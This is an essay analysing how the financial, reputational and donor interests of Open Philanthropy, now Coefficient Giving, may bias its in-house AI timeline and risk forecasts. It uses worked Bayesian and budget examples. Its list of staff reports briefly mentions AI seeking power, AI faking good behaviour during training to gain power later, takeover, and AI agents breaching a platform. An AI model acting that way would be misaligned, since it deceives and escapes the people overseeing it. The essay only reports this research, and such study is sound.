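# Independence problems when an AI safety funder produces its own forecasts

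## Open Philanthropy's AI forecasts and what independence means

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco and a major funder of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale harm. From 2019 its staff also forecast when advanced AI would arrive, how quickly it would change the world and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. These forecasts were relevant to how much the organisation should spend on AI, so it had a stake in the results as well as choosing the questions and paying for the work. Anyone relying on the forecasts has to ask whether that stake affected the results.

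The organisation grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became a separate body in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and Good Ventures has supplied most of its money since. In the press release on its change of name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported giving more than $4 billion since 2014 and described a shift from one main philanthropic partner to several. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The shift is recent, so for nearly all the years in which staff wrote the forecasts, the organisation worked mainly with a single donor.

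Open Philanthropy's method for choosing causes explains why it wanted forecasts. It compares causes on three criteria, set out in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how much philanthropic money the cause already attracts, since a dollar tends to achieve more where others give little. Tractability is how much additional progress philanthropic money can bring about. All three are at least roughly measurable for lead poisoning. It kills about a million people a year, it attracted $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding before the organisation's new lead fund began, and blood lead levels in Bangladesh fell by roughly 30% after the authorities acted against contaminated turmeric.

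AI is different, because its importance rests on events that have not happened. A 5% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive comes to 400 million expected deaths, or four centuries of deaths from lead poisoning at the present rate. A 0.05% chance comes to 4 million, or four years of them. (Counting future generations would raise both figures enormously.) Whether AI deserves a large budget or a modest one depends mostly on which of those probabilities the funder accepts. When to spend the money depends on when transformative AI will arrive. If it is a century away, much of the research that a funder pays for today will be obsolete by then. If it is five years away, money held in reserve may be spent too late to help.

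Open Philanthropy's planning documents show how much its giving depended on beliefs about AI. It divided its giving between "near-termist" work, such as global health, and "long-termist" work, which aims to improve civilisation's distant prospects and which included AI. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation and led it for many years, called its in-house research on AI "crucial" for deciding the split. He also repeated an earlier statement that more than half of all available capital would quite likely go to the long-termist side. Beliefs about AI still affect funding. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI grantmaking expected AI safety commitments to pass $1 billion in 2026, and the first reason given for the urgency was that transformative AI may come sooner than many experts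 had thought.

### The worldview investigations team

In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced a new function at Open Philanthropy with the working name "worldview investigations". Its staff would identify debatable views that drove the organisation's choice of causes, examine the arguments on each side, and write them up so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial likelihood of arriving by 2036. The organisation used "transformative" to describe AI that could match or surpass human intelligence and dramatically alter the course of civilisation. Karnofsky added that it would be a major benefit if the work changed the organisation's mind or the minds of people who disagreed with it. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy was erring on the side of holding money in reserve until it had more confidence in its priorities.

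Karnofsky had already addressed the example question in 2016, around the time the organisation launched its AI grantmaking, when he argued that there was a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. The team therefore began from a belief its employer had already acted on.

Nick Beckstead led the work at first. Joe Carlsmith, a former philosophy graduate student, joined full-time in early 2019 and eventually took over. He looked back on the project in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), as he left for an AI company. The work went slowly. Karnofsky explained after the first year that the questions drew on several fields without matching the methods of any one, so analysts had to learn large literatures in which they would never be truly expert. For a time, the team dropped its other AI questions and worked only on whether there was a strong case for transformative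 AI within a couple of decades.

Carlsmith recalls an early summary of the hypotheses under investigation: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Each hypothesis, if true, strengthens the case for spending on AI. He sorts the main reports under these four headings. Open Philanthropy staff described most of those reports in a 2024 list, *Key writings on AI development from Open Philanthropy staff*.

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In a 2020 report, Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. In a draft report on "biological anchors" the same year, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train a transformative model, and when better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger budgets would put that within a leading developer's reach. Tom Davidson, in his 2021 report on "semi-informative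 priors", set aside the technical details of AI and reasoned from the history of other technologies.

"AI fast" is about how fast the change happens once it begins. In 2023, Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them.

Two reports dealt with AI's effect on the economy ("AI big"). David Roodman modelled the long-run path of economic growth. In a 2021 report, Davidson noted that the richest countries have grown at about 2% a year since 1900, and judged it plausible that AI able to replace most workers would push growth to ten times that rate by 2100.

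The largest group came under "AI bad":

- Carlsmith examined the argument that AI systems might seek power over humans and so threaten humanity's survival (a draft in 2021, a shorter essay in 2023).
- Cotra argued in 2022 that a takeover by AI is more likely than not if companies race ahead with the most straightforward training methods.
- A second Carlsmith report, in 2023, asked whether AI systems would fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later, and called this "disturbingly plausible".
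- Carlsmith later wrote on what it would mean to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend.
- Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, with Rose Hadshar, studied how a small group of people could use AI to stage a coup.

Carlsmith also says the team agreed at an early meeting that a thoughtful person who distrusted the staff and their advisers should still be able to understand the organisation's views on AI, and then either be persuaded or show where those views were wrong. The team took as its model GiveWell's public write-ups on the cost-effectiveness of anti-malarial bednets. It knew that most readers would not read the reports in depth, but hoped that some would spot-check them.

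That is an unusually demanding aim for a foundation, and the published reports are long and explicit enough to show that Open Philanthropy took it seriously. But the bednet comparison makes the forecasts look slightly better grounded than they are. Sceptics can check GiveWell's numbers against randomised trials that other people ran, whereas a date for transformative AI ultimately rests on somebody's judgement about what a brain's computing power implies for a machine.

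Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith all left in 2025. In a March 2026 letter, the chief executive named rebuilding an AI research team as a "potential priority" for the year, this time to inform grantmaking more directly. How far readers can rely on such research is therefore a question about future reports as well as old ones.

### Independence, accuracy and transparency

What Carlsmith describes is transparency. It is easy to mistake for independence, and both are easy to mistake for accuracy.

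A forecast is independent if the same researchers, with the same evidence, would have published the same number for a funder that preferred the opposite answer. Nobody can run this experiment, so institutions look at reporting lines instead. Picciotto, in *The Logic of Evaluation Independence and Its Relevance to International Financial Institutions*, treats it as critical that evaluators do not report to the people in charge of what they evaluate. According to *Independence*, a page from the evaluation office of the Central American development bank BCIE, the reason is that a conflict of interest can arise when managers alone assess their own activities. The worldview team fell short of this standard from the start, because its members worked for the organisation whose priorities they were examining. This does not show that working there changed any of their forecasts, which is much harder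 to establish.

Accuracy is agreement with what happens. It is awkward to judge for probabilities, because a single event cannot refute a forecast of 10%.

Transparency means that readers can see how an author reached a conclusion and how sure the author is of each part. Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's guidance on the subject, lists open data, descriptions of methods and conflict-of-interest statements as norms that help. He criticizes scientific papers whose authors say little about how confident they are, or cite a whole book for a specific claim without a page number.

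A forecast can be independent, accurate or transparent without having either of the other two qualities. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in 2045. An economist with no stake in the matter had predicted 2120 without showing any reasoning, so the forecast was independent but neither accurate nor transparent. An analyst at a foundation had predicted 2045, also without showing any reasoning, because the director hoped for a date around then. The analyst would have chosen 2045 whatever the evidence, so the forecast was accurate only by luck. A consultant to a chip maker had published every equation and source, but had predicted 2028 by choosing at each step the assumption that brought the date forward. That forecast was transparent, but it was wrong and biased in the client's favour.

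Transparency does help with the other two, because a reader who can see an assumption can replace it and run the numbers again. It helps less with judgements about what to investigate. Karnofsky noted that the team's analysts constantly had to make difficult calls about which sub-questions to investigate thoroughly and which only superficially. A reader can check the steps in a finished report but will have trouble noticing one that the author never took. Some of the work was also unpublished. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky counted "a number of reports" on AI timelines, of which three were publicly available. And in *How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Open Philanthropy declined to adopt near-comprehensive disclosure as a goal, though it thought the goal right for GiveWell. That is a defensible choice for a grantmaker, but it means outsiders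 can see more of the forecasts than of how those forecasts affected the budget.

### Conflicts of interest, individual and institutional

Researchers questioned about their interests often reply that critics should judge only the work, an argument long familiar in medicine. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, part of a 2009 US National Academies report on medical research, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. A forecaster's primary interest is getting the answer right. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends and colleagues. A conflict therefore exists whether or not anybody gives in to it, and pointing it out accuses nobody of dishonesty. The text also notes evidence that people can be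 influenced in this way without being aware of it.

Its answer to "judge my work" was that many of the people a decision affects cannot judge it, that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done, and that many decisions are close calls that honest people could decide either way. These problems are greater for AI forecasts than for drug trials, because there are more close calls and the outcome may be decades off.

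A staff member has an individual conflict of interest when their private interests clash with their official duties, as when an analyst who forecasts AI progress owns shares in an AI company. An organisation has an institutional conflict of interest when its own interest in an answer clashes with its task of finding the right one. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009), another chapter of the same report, limits the term to the financial interests of the institution or its senior officials. That definition is too narrow for a foundation, which gives its money away and earns no return from a forecast, but can still have past commitments to justify, programmes to expand and a reputation for foresight to protect.

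Every analyst on a team could be free of outside ties, and so pass an ordinary conflict-of-interest policy, while their employer has a strong interest in what they find. Such institutional conflicts are also harder to police than individual ones. The Institute of Medicine observed that a large institution can usually find someone to review an individual's conflict who does not stand to gain from it. When the conflict is the institution's own, the officers who would review it may themselves benefit.

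An interest of either kind can enter a forecast by four routes:

1. The choice of questions. The people who set the agenda can leave out the question whose answer would be unwelcome, and every report can then be honest while the set as a whole leans one way.
2. The choice of reviewers. Critics who share the author's starting assumptions will find errors in the arithmetic and miss errors in the premises.
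3. Staff incentives. Pay, promotion, friendships and later jobs may depend on the answer, or seem to.
4. Influence on outside opinion. A funder that supports much of a field may later cite the field's agreement as confirmation, although its own grants helped to produce it.

Open Philanthropy partly addressed these problems by saying that the reports expressed their authors' personal views. The 2024 list of writings carries a notice that they do not represent an institutional view on AI and that "No such view exists", since staff and grantees often disagree. The notice deserves some credit because a researcher who speaks only for himself has less need to match the organization's position, and the disagreement was real. Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, wrote in the 2026 letter that he had at first doubted whether the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

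But labelling a belief "personal" identifies who holds it without showing what shaped it, which is what matters for independence. An employer can shape personal beliefs simply by deciding whom to hire and what to assign them. The organisation also did not treat these beliefs as private opinions. Karnofsky set up the team to examine "debatable views *we* hold" (emphasis added) and wanted to use its results to divide up capital. Karnofsky and Berger noted in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that Karnofsky also built much of the research into his blog series arguing that this could be the most important century in human history. A personal estimate that changes a budget has the same effect as an official one, and is in one respect harder to check, because outsiders have no official figure to compare with the spending.

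Some critics assume that the estimates did affect the budget. The post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* claims that poorly founded beliefs about AI "were in control of funding". But it argues that the organisation expected transformative AI too late and put the risk too low, whereas a funder looking for reasons to spend more on AI would be expected to make the opposite error.

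## Identify what the funder gains or loses from the answer

Coefficient Giving's interests as an AI safety funder are more mixed than those of a drug company that sponsors a trial, which gains if the drug works. Some of its interests favour a large risk that arrives soon, while others favour a milder answer. The balance has shifted since its staff wrote most of the reports.

### Budget, reputation and donors

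The most direct interest is the AI programme's share of the budget. Coefficient Giving tries to spread its money so that the last dollar spent on each cause does about the same amount of good. Under that rule, a higher estimate of AI risk raises the estimated return on AI grants, so more money should go to them until the returns are equal again. In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", so a gain for AI can be a loss for global health or farm animals. Its grants for technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

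A bigger share of the funding helps the AI programme's staff and grantees much more than it helps the organisation as a whole. Moskovitz and Tuna are giving away a fortune that Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put at $20 billion, and a dollar that the AI programme loses would probably go to another cause through the same organisation. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028, of which $1 billion is for 2026. With that much going to malaria and other global health programmes, the organisation does not need a frightening AI forecast to keep operating.

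The funder's reputation is more exposed. Berger told an interviewer that recent AI progress made the organisation's early bets "look quite prescient" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The March letter lists the early funding of AI safety among the organisation's biggest wins. In September 2026 the organisation was recruiting founders for new AI safety initiatives, and the front page of Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* opened with "The world is not ready for transformative AI." A staff researcher who concluded that the risk was small would contradict both the recruitment campaign and the organisation's account of its success.

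A funder can also gain a reputation for foresight by forecasting accurately, but only on questions that resolve soon. If it is badly wrong about next year's models, it will have to explain the error next year, but it won't have to explain a wrong probability of catastrophe by 2070 for decades, if ever. On questions like that, the safest way for it to look far-sighted is to stay consistent with what it has already said.

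Attracting new donors is a third, growing interest. Coefficient Giving's team for donors other than Good Ventures grew from 2 people to 10 in 2025. In *Custom grant portfolios*, the organisation tells these donors that it chooses causes strategically and maximises cost-effectiveness within each one, and it cites more than 5,000 formal grant investigations since 2012. It is offering them its judgement about causes, and its AI forecasts are a conspicuous example of that judgement.

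Which forecast attracts donors depends on the donor. People who made their money at an AI company mostly expect AI to be very powerful, and many of Anthropic's staff seem to think even its current valuation is too low, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A report that put transformative AI in 2090 would probably strike them as obtuse. They might also dislike a report concluding that nobody, including their employer, should be building such systems. The most convenient answer for these donors is that AI will be enormously powerful and dangerous enough to need philanthropy, but safe enough for a careful company to develop. This is an inference from the donors' position, and there is no direct evidence that their preferences have affected any forecast.

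The funder also has an interest in less alarming forecasts, because the whole subject may put off more traditional donors. When Smith asked about unusual causes such as the welfare of shrimp, Berger said, "I think being weird is a cost." He recalled that a decade ago people found the interest in AI safety "really weird". Many early employees sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible. Smith notes that the affiliation made the organisation a target for people in the AI industry who think safety fears are overstated, and Berger conceded that the label carries "a lot of baggage". These pressures favour later dates, lower probabilities and more hedging, since a 5% chance of catastrophe is much easier to defend to other philanthropists than a 50% chance.

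These pressures have changed over time. When Cotra circulated her draft on timelines in 2020, Anthropic did not exist, few wealthy people cared about AI risk, and looking alarmist was probably the larger worry. By 2026 the organisation was publicly proud of its early warnings and expected a great deal of new money from people who shared them. How a reader should adjust for bias therefore depends on when a report was written. Caution may have led the early reports to put AI too late and the risk too low, which would fit the complaint made about them. Anything that a rebuilt research team publishes now is more likely to be biased in the opposite direction.

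### Shares in AI companies and the money expected from them

An investor in an AI company gains if AI becomes powerful and profitable, and loses if governments stop development because they think it is too dangerous. The investor therefore has a financial reason to favour "AI soon" and "AI big", but not the more extreme versions of "AI bad".

Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. Tuna has said that the couple moved the holding into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 so that any significant return would go to philanthropy, and to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. The transfer deals with private enrichment but leaves an institutional interest, because a rise in the share price would still mean more money to give away. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

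Press estimates are a poor basis for judging how large that interest is. A tax filing would be better. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, the annual return that American private foundations file, shows assets of $5.86 billion for the year to June 2023, including $2.41 billion in corporate stock, and no new investments made for charitable purposes that year. But those headline totals do not put a value on any Anthropic shares, and they would not include shares that Moskovitz owned personally. Without a number from a filing or from the owners, a reader can be confident about the direction of this interest but not about its size.

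Coefficient Giving itself also invests in companies, since some safety and biosecurity work happens at for-profit firms. Under a rule it adopted in October 2026, its standard practice will be to donate the equity it receives immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds mosquito nets, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The stated purpose is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent". By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies Coefficient Giving funds.

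Donating the shares is a better remedy than disclosure because Coefficient Giving no longer holds the asset. It may still have a small interest in their value, because it already pays for the foundation's nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and has promised $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. If the shares became very valuable, the foundation would need less from Coefficient Giving, which could spend the difference elsewhere. But the foundation has said that it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, so a windfall would mostly buy extra nets. The larger limitation is that the rule applies to equity from Coefficient Giving's own investments, but not to what its donors own or what future donors might give.

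Those future gifts could be much larger than any shareholding. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that spending 10% of that each year would come to roughly $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and writes that it and the OpenAI Foundation are expected to be the two main vehicles for the money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

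Coefficient Giving is on course to give away $2 billion in 2026, about twice what it gave in 2025. If 5% of the projected $40 billion passed through it, that alone would match its 2026 giving.

The $40 billion is a projection, though, and Berger said he had "basically no idea" how large his organisation would become. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations, and some will compete with Coefficient Giving for the same wealth. If stockholders approve the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would put 5% of its shares into a fund it wholly owns. Its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, and none of these shares would need to pass through an outside grantmaker.

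When Smith raised the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said that his organisation didn't have the personal stakes that others had in the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that its work overlapped a good deal with the OpenAI Foundation's. Anthropic doesn't own or control Coefficient Giving, but that doesn't settle whether the organisation is independent of Anthropic's fortunes, because a grantmaker can hope for money from people who don't own or control it.

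Berger also described the prospective Anthropic donors as just a bunch of individuals, and it is a fair point in his favour that there is no single patron to please. *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these donors could influence the field without coordinating. They would share a social network, advisers, sources of information and a financial interest in Anthropic's success, which the essay says would produce enough agreement to shape which safety work gets funded. Its author admits that Anthropic's staff hold diverse views and that employees of drug companies regularly donate to critics of the industry. Growing government funding for AI safety also counts against the argument. The essay presents the convergence as a testable prediction, and for now it should be treated only as a prediction.

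Stan (2026) makes the related argument, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that if the next wave of grants to safety organisations comes from AI fortunes, independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies will depend on those companies' valuations. OpenAI, for example, brought in the safety organisation Redwood Research to help analyse how its AI agents had breached the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. The equivalent worry for forecasts is that a research team could publish freely on the dangers of AI in general but never ask how much Anthropic adds to them.

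### What the conflict-of-interest policy covers

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a published summary of its internal rules, defines a conflict as an actual or perceived clash "between an individual's private interests and their official Coefficient responsibilities". It replaces a version that Open Philanthropy had on its website in 2025. Only the organisation's name has changed in the definition, but the newer text drops a list of examples, such as a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, and adds a section on non-profit boards.

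"Grant investigators", the staff who investigate or recommend grants, have the most detailed duties. Each must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, including relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and must update it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list, consulting the leadership and sometimes the investigator, and recommends what to do. The mildest measure is to tell the other people who approve the grant. A more serious conflict may call for an independent reviewer or require the investigator to withdraw. All staff must follow rules on gifts, outside payments and trading. Those who make active personal investments must also follow an internal policy that covers individual stocks and bets on prediction markets. Including prediction markets is sensible because the organisation employs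 forecasters.

This is a serious policy for individual conflicts. Berger, for example, disclosed in a footnote to the March letter that his wife had joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that his organisation funds. The policy suits this kind of case because the relationship is specific, colleagues can know about it, and somebody else can decide on the grant. The new section on boards also addresses a past problem. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025), and for part of that time he oversaw Open Philanthropy's research on AI while owing a duty to a company building it. Coefficient Giving now generally discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards, because a board member's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can clash with their job.

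But the interests described above mostly belong to the organisation rather than to any individual. Under the published definition, an analyst without outside ties has no conflict to disclose, even if a low estimate of AI risk would embarrass the organisation and a high one would please prospective donors.

The procedures would not fit the case either. A researcher who writes forecasts but does not investigate or recommend grants does not have to keep an annual list and has only a general duty to report conflicts that arise. The legal team and the leadership who would judge an institutional conflict work for the institution. An organisation that wants to publish its own forecast cannot withdraw from it, though withdrawal is the strongest remedy for an individual. The summary also does not cover the holdings of the donors whose money Coefficient Giving directs. The full internal policy may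 go further, but outsiders have not seen it and so cannot rely on it.

One published norm, in Coefficient Giving's *Operating Values*, is that staff aspire to treat improving the world as more important than the organisation itself. This may well influence how people behave, but it does not make anyone responsible for checking whether a convenient forecast received less scrutiny than an inconvenient one would have. The Against Malaria Foundation commitment is a more useful precedent because the organisation identified an interest of its own, named the work it might compromise and gave the asset away. However, the organisation cannot give away its reputation or its hopes of new donors in the same way.

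### How much an answer can change the budget

An interest in the answer matters more when a small change in the forecast would change a decision. The following example is invented, but its two probabilities resemble Carlsmith's early estimate and a lower one from superforecasters (people who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments) who reviewed his argument.

Suppose that a funder pays for any grant whose expected good per dollar is at least equal to a fixed threshold. One AI safety grant would remove a small fraction of the total risk from AI, so its value is proportional to that risk:

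value of the grant, as a multiple of the threshold = 0.5 × (risk in percentage points)

If the risk is 5%, the grant is worth 2.5 times the threshold and the funder funds it. If the risk is 1%, the grant is worth half the threshold and the funder rejects it. The decision changes at 2%, so an error that moves the estimate from 1.5% to 2.5% changes the outcome, while a larger error from 10% to 5% does not.

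A real programme has many grants of varying quality, so its budget responds more gradually to the risk estimate. Suppose that two weaker grants are worth 1.5 and 1.1 times the threshold at a risk of 5%. If the estimate falls to 4%, they are worth 1.2 and 0.88 times the threshold, and the funder drops the second. If it falls to 3%, the first is worth 0.9 times the threshold, and the funder drops that too. At 1%, the funder drops every grant. A team that raised its estimate by one percentage point, well within the range of honest disagreement, could keep a marginal grant funded without anybody noticing.

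The example assumes that the grant removes the same fraction of the risk whether the risk is high or low, which may be wrong. If the risk is only 1% because the technical problem is fairly easy, the same research might remove a larger fraction of it, and the grant would lose less of its value than the formula implies.

Berger told Smith that the organisation first became interested in AI because it was "a low probability, but a really big outcome, and that justifies this attention". This suggests a different objection, that the example's formula may put far too low a value on avoiding a catastrophe. If the loss of future generations makes a catastrophe ten times as bad as the formula implies, the first grant is worth 25 times the threshold at a risk of 5% and 5 times at 1%. Even the weakest of the three grants is worth 2.2 times the threshold at 1%. The funder would make all three grants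 on either estimate, so a bias between 1% and 5% would not affect its choice.

This is a good argument for having some AI programme, and it makes the decision to start one less dependent on in-house forecasts. It is much weaker as a guide to how large the programme should be. If dozens of grants score many times above its threshold, a funder with a limited budget has to raise the threshold, and then the difference between 1% and 5% again determines how many AI grants beat the best opportunities in malaria or animal welfare. The argument also relies more on the value of the future, another number that the same funder chooses. And if the probability hardly mattered, Open Philanthropy would have had little reason to pay the worldview team for years.

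### How much to discount an interested team

A forecast from an interested source is still evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong it is. The ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, and a higher ratio means stronger support for the claim.

Consider a second invented example, in which the claim is that AI poses a large risk. An independent team would report "large risk" 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false, since the question is hard and honest teams make mistakes. An interested team would report "large risk" 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratios are

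independent team: 0.90 / 0.30 = 3

interested team: 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6

A reader who starts at 20% has odds of 0.25 to 1 that the claim is true. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43%. Multiplying by 1.6 gives odds of about 0.40, or 28%. The report should raise the reader's probability in both cases, but only about a third as much when it comes from the interested team.

Nearly all of the damage comes from the 60%. The interested team is slightly better than the independent one at raising the alarm when there is cause for it, but it also often raises the alarm when there is none. This can happen without anyone lying, simply because the team checks a low result twice and a high result once, or because the organisation tends to hire people who already worry about AI.

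With the same numbers, the result changes when the interested team reports "small risk". It would report this 5% of the time if the risk were large and 40% of the time if it were small, a ratio of 1 to 8. The independent team would report it 10% and 70% of the time, a ratio of 1 to 7. The reader's probability that the risk is large drops from 20% to 3.0% after the interested team's report, and to 3.4% after the independent team's. A conclusion against the author's interest is therefore slightly stronger evidence than the same conclusion from a neutral party.

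To decide how much weight a report's conclusions deserve, a reader has to know which conclusions served the funder's interest when the report was written. If the fear of looking alarmist dominated at Open Philanthropy in 2020, its staff's more worrying conclusions that year went against the organisation's interest and deserve extra weight. If pride in early warnings and the hope of AI money dominate at Coefficient Giving now, a worrying conclusion in 2026 deserves less weight. The discount applies mainly to readers who trust the headline number without working through the assumptions.

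## Check how the questions were chosen

Honest researchers can mislead their readers if an interested party chooses what they study. A drug company, for example, can choose a weak rival to test its drug against. In the earlier invented example, a grant's value, as a multiple of the funder's threshold, was 0.5 × the risk in percentage points. Staff forecast the risk but not the 0.5, which stands for everything else, including how much of the risk the grant removes and whether it does damage elsewhere. The funder accepted the grant at a risk of 5%. But if the true multiplier is 0.1, the grant is worth only half the threshold and the funder should reject it, even if the 5% forecast is exactly right.

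An honest study of a risk can lower an estimate as easily as raise it, so studying only the risk does not by itself bias the result. The choice misleads if the person making it can guess the answer, or if readers assume that the unstudied factors are favourable. Readers' assumptions are probably the bigger problem here, because a long report on the risk makes the whole programme look well researched. A funder can influence the outcome by picking the topics, by defining each question itself or through its staff, and by deciding which results to finish and publish.

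### Topics

Open Philanthropy's four hypotheses ("AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad") are mainly about importance, only one of its three criteria for choosing causes. "AI soon" and "AI fast" also bear somewhat on tractability. Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he had once thought technical work done today would probably be irrelevant by the time transformative AI arrived, and that a real chance of its arriving within 20 years weakened that objection. But a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive doesn't establish whether a particular grant would help, and none of the four hypotheses is about neglectedness.

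This matters because the criteria are, as Oehlsen (2024) describes them in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, proxies for expected cost-effectiveness in areas where estimating it directly is too difficult or error-prone. Spending on an enormous problem can still be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to reduce it.

Tractability was also the criterion Karnofsky called his "biggest reservation" about AI in 2016. He conceded that work on such a distant and poorly understood technology "could easily be futile". In response, he listed technical problems that researchers could already work on, such as designing systems that learn people's values or that will not seize control of their own reward signal. He argued that even if this work led nowhere, funding it would build a community able to tackle the problem later. A year earlier, the organisation had published a shallow investigation,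 also called *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, to help it decide whether to look further.

Staff later wrote more on possible solutions. Open Philanthropy's 2024 list of key writings includes Karnofsky's essays on reading an AI's "digital brain", limiting its abilities and using some systems to check others. It also includes a case for careers in information security and Davidson's proposal to train models to deceive so that people can learn to detect deception. As the organisation describes them, these pieces discuss what might work rather than estimate how much risk a given sum of money would remove. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), the team's main report on the danger, explicitly leaves out the available interventions and how they compare with work on other issues.

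Open Philanthropy did plan to examine whether its grants worked. In the post announcing the worldview team, Karnofsky also announced an "impact evaluation" function to provide "some degree of independent assessment". The evaluations began with criminal justice and farm animal welfare, where results come sooner. A year later, Karnofsky reported one major case study and several smaller ones in progress, all internal because many relied on frank conversations with grantees. It was reasonable to start with those two areas, since the absence of an AI catastrophe is almost no evidence about whether the AI grants helped to prevent one. Evaluators could still have asked a more modest question about the AI grants, such as whether AI developers used the research.

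The possibility that safety grants speed up AI received less attention. Karnofsky's list of ways the funder could do harm included alarmist press coverage, premature regulation, hostility from AI researchers, and poorly chosen research that led people to take the subject less seriously, but not acceleration. If anything, he worried that regulation might slow down systems that then posed few risks and did a lot of good. No piece in the 2024 list is mainly about grants speeding up AI, though the list is a selection and individual grant write-ups may discuss it. The question is awkward for a safety funder because the researchers it trains may go on to make AI more capable, which could bring forward the danger the funder is trying to reduce.

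On how AI compares with other causes, the organisation had identified the gap itself, two years before it set up the team. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, put cross-cause comparison at the top of his list and called the existing method "very intuitive and heuristic". He specifically asked how to compare small, hard-to-measure reductions in catastrophic risk with other kinds of grants. Three later publications bear on this:

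- In its 2018 update on priorities, Open Philanthropy explained why it did not rank every grant on a single scale. Doing so would probably have put all its money behind one worldview, so it divided the money among several.
- Cotra gave a rough figure in a podcast interview. Research to speed up the response to new pathogens would cost about $200 trillion per "world saved", which comes to $25,000 for each of the 8 billion people alive. She treated this as a conservative benchmark and said that the organisation thought AI work was currently more cost-effective.
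- Oehlsen's paper sets out the comparison method at length, but Open Philanthropy's abstract limits it to the "Global Health and Wellbeing" portfolio, which does not include AI.

The funder addressed these questions in essays, a ranking in an interview and a methods paper about other causes, but it produced several long technical reports on the size and timing of the risk.

One defence of this allocation is that importance deserves most of the attention. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* explains that the organisation now gives importance significantly more weight than it used to and tractability somewhat less, because a problem that looks intractable in year two may be tractable by year five. That is a sound reason to distrust any single guess about tractability, but a problem's actual tractability still matters just as much. An organisation that has mostly researched importance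 will also naturally find importance the easiest criterion to rely on.

### Definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under this definition, asking when transformative AI will arrive is partly asking how large AI's effects will be, because a machine as clever as a person would not count if it changed the economy only slowly.

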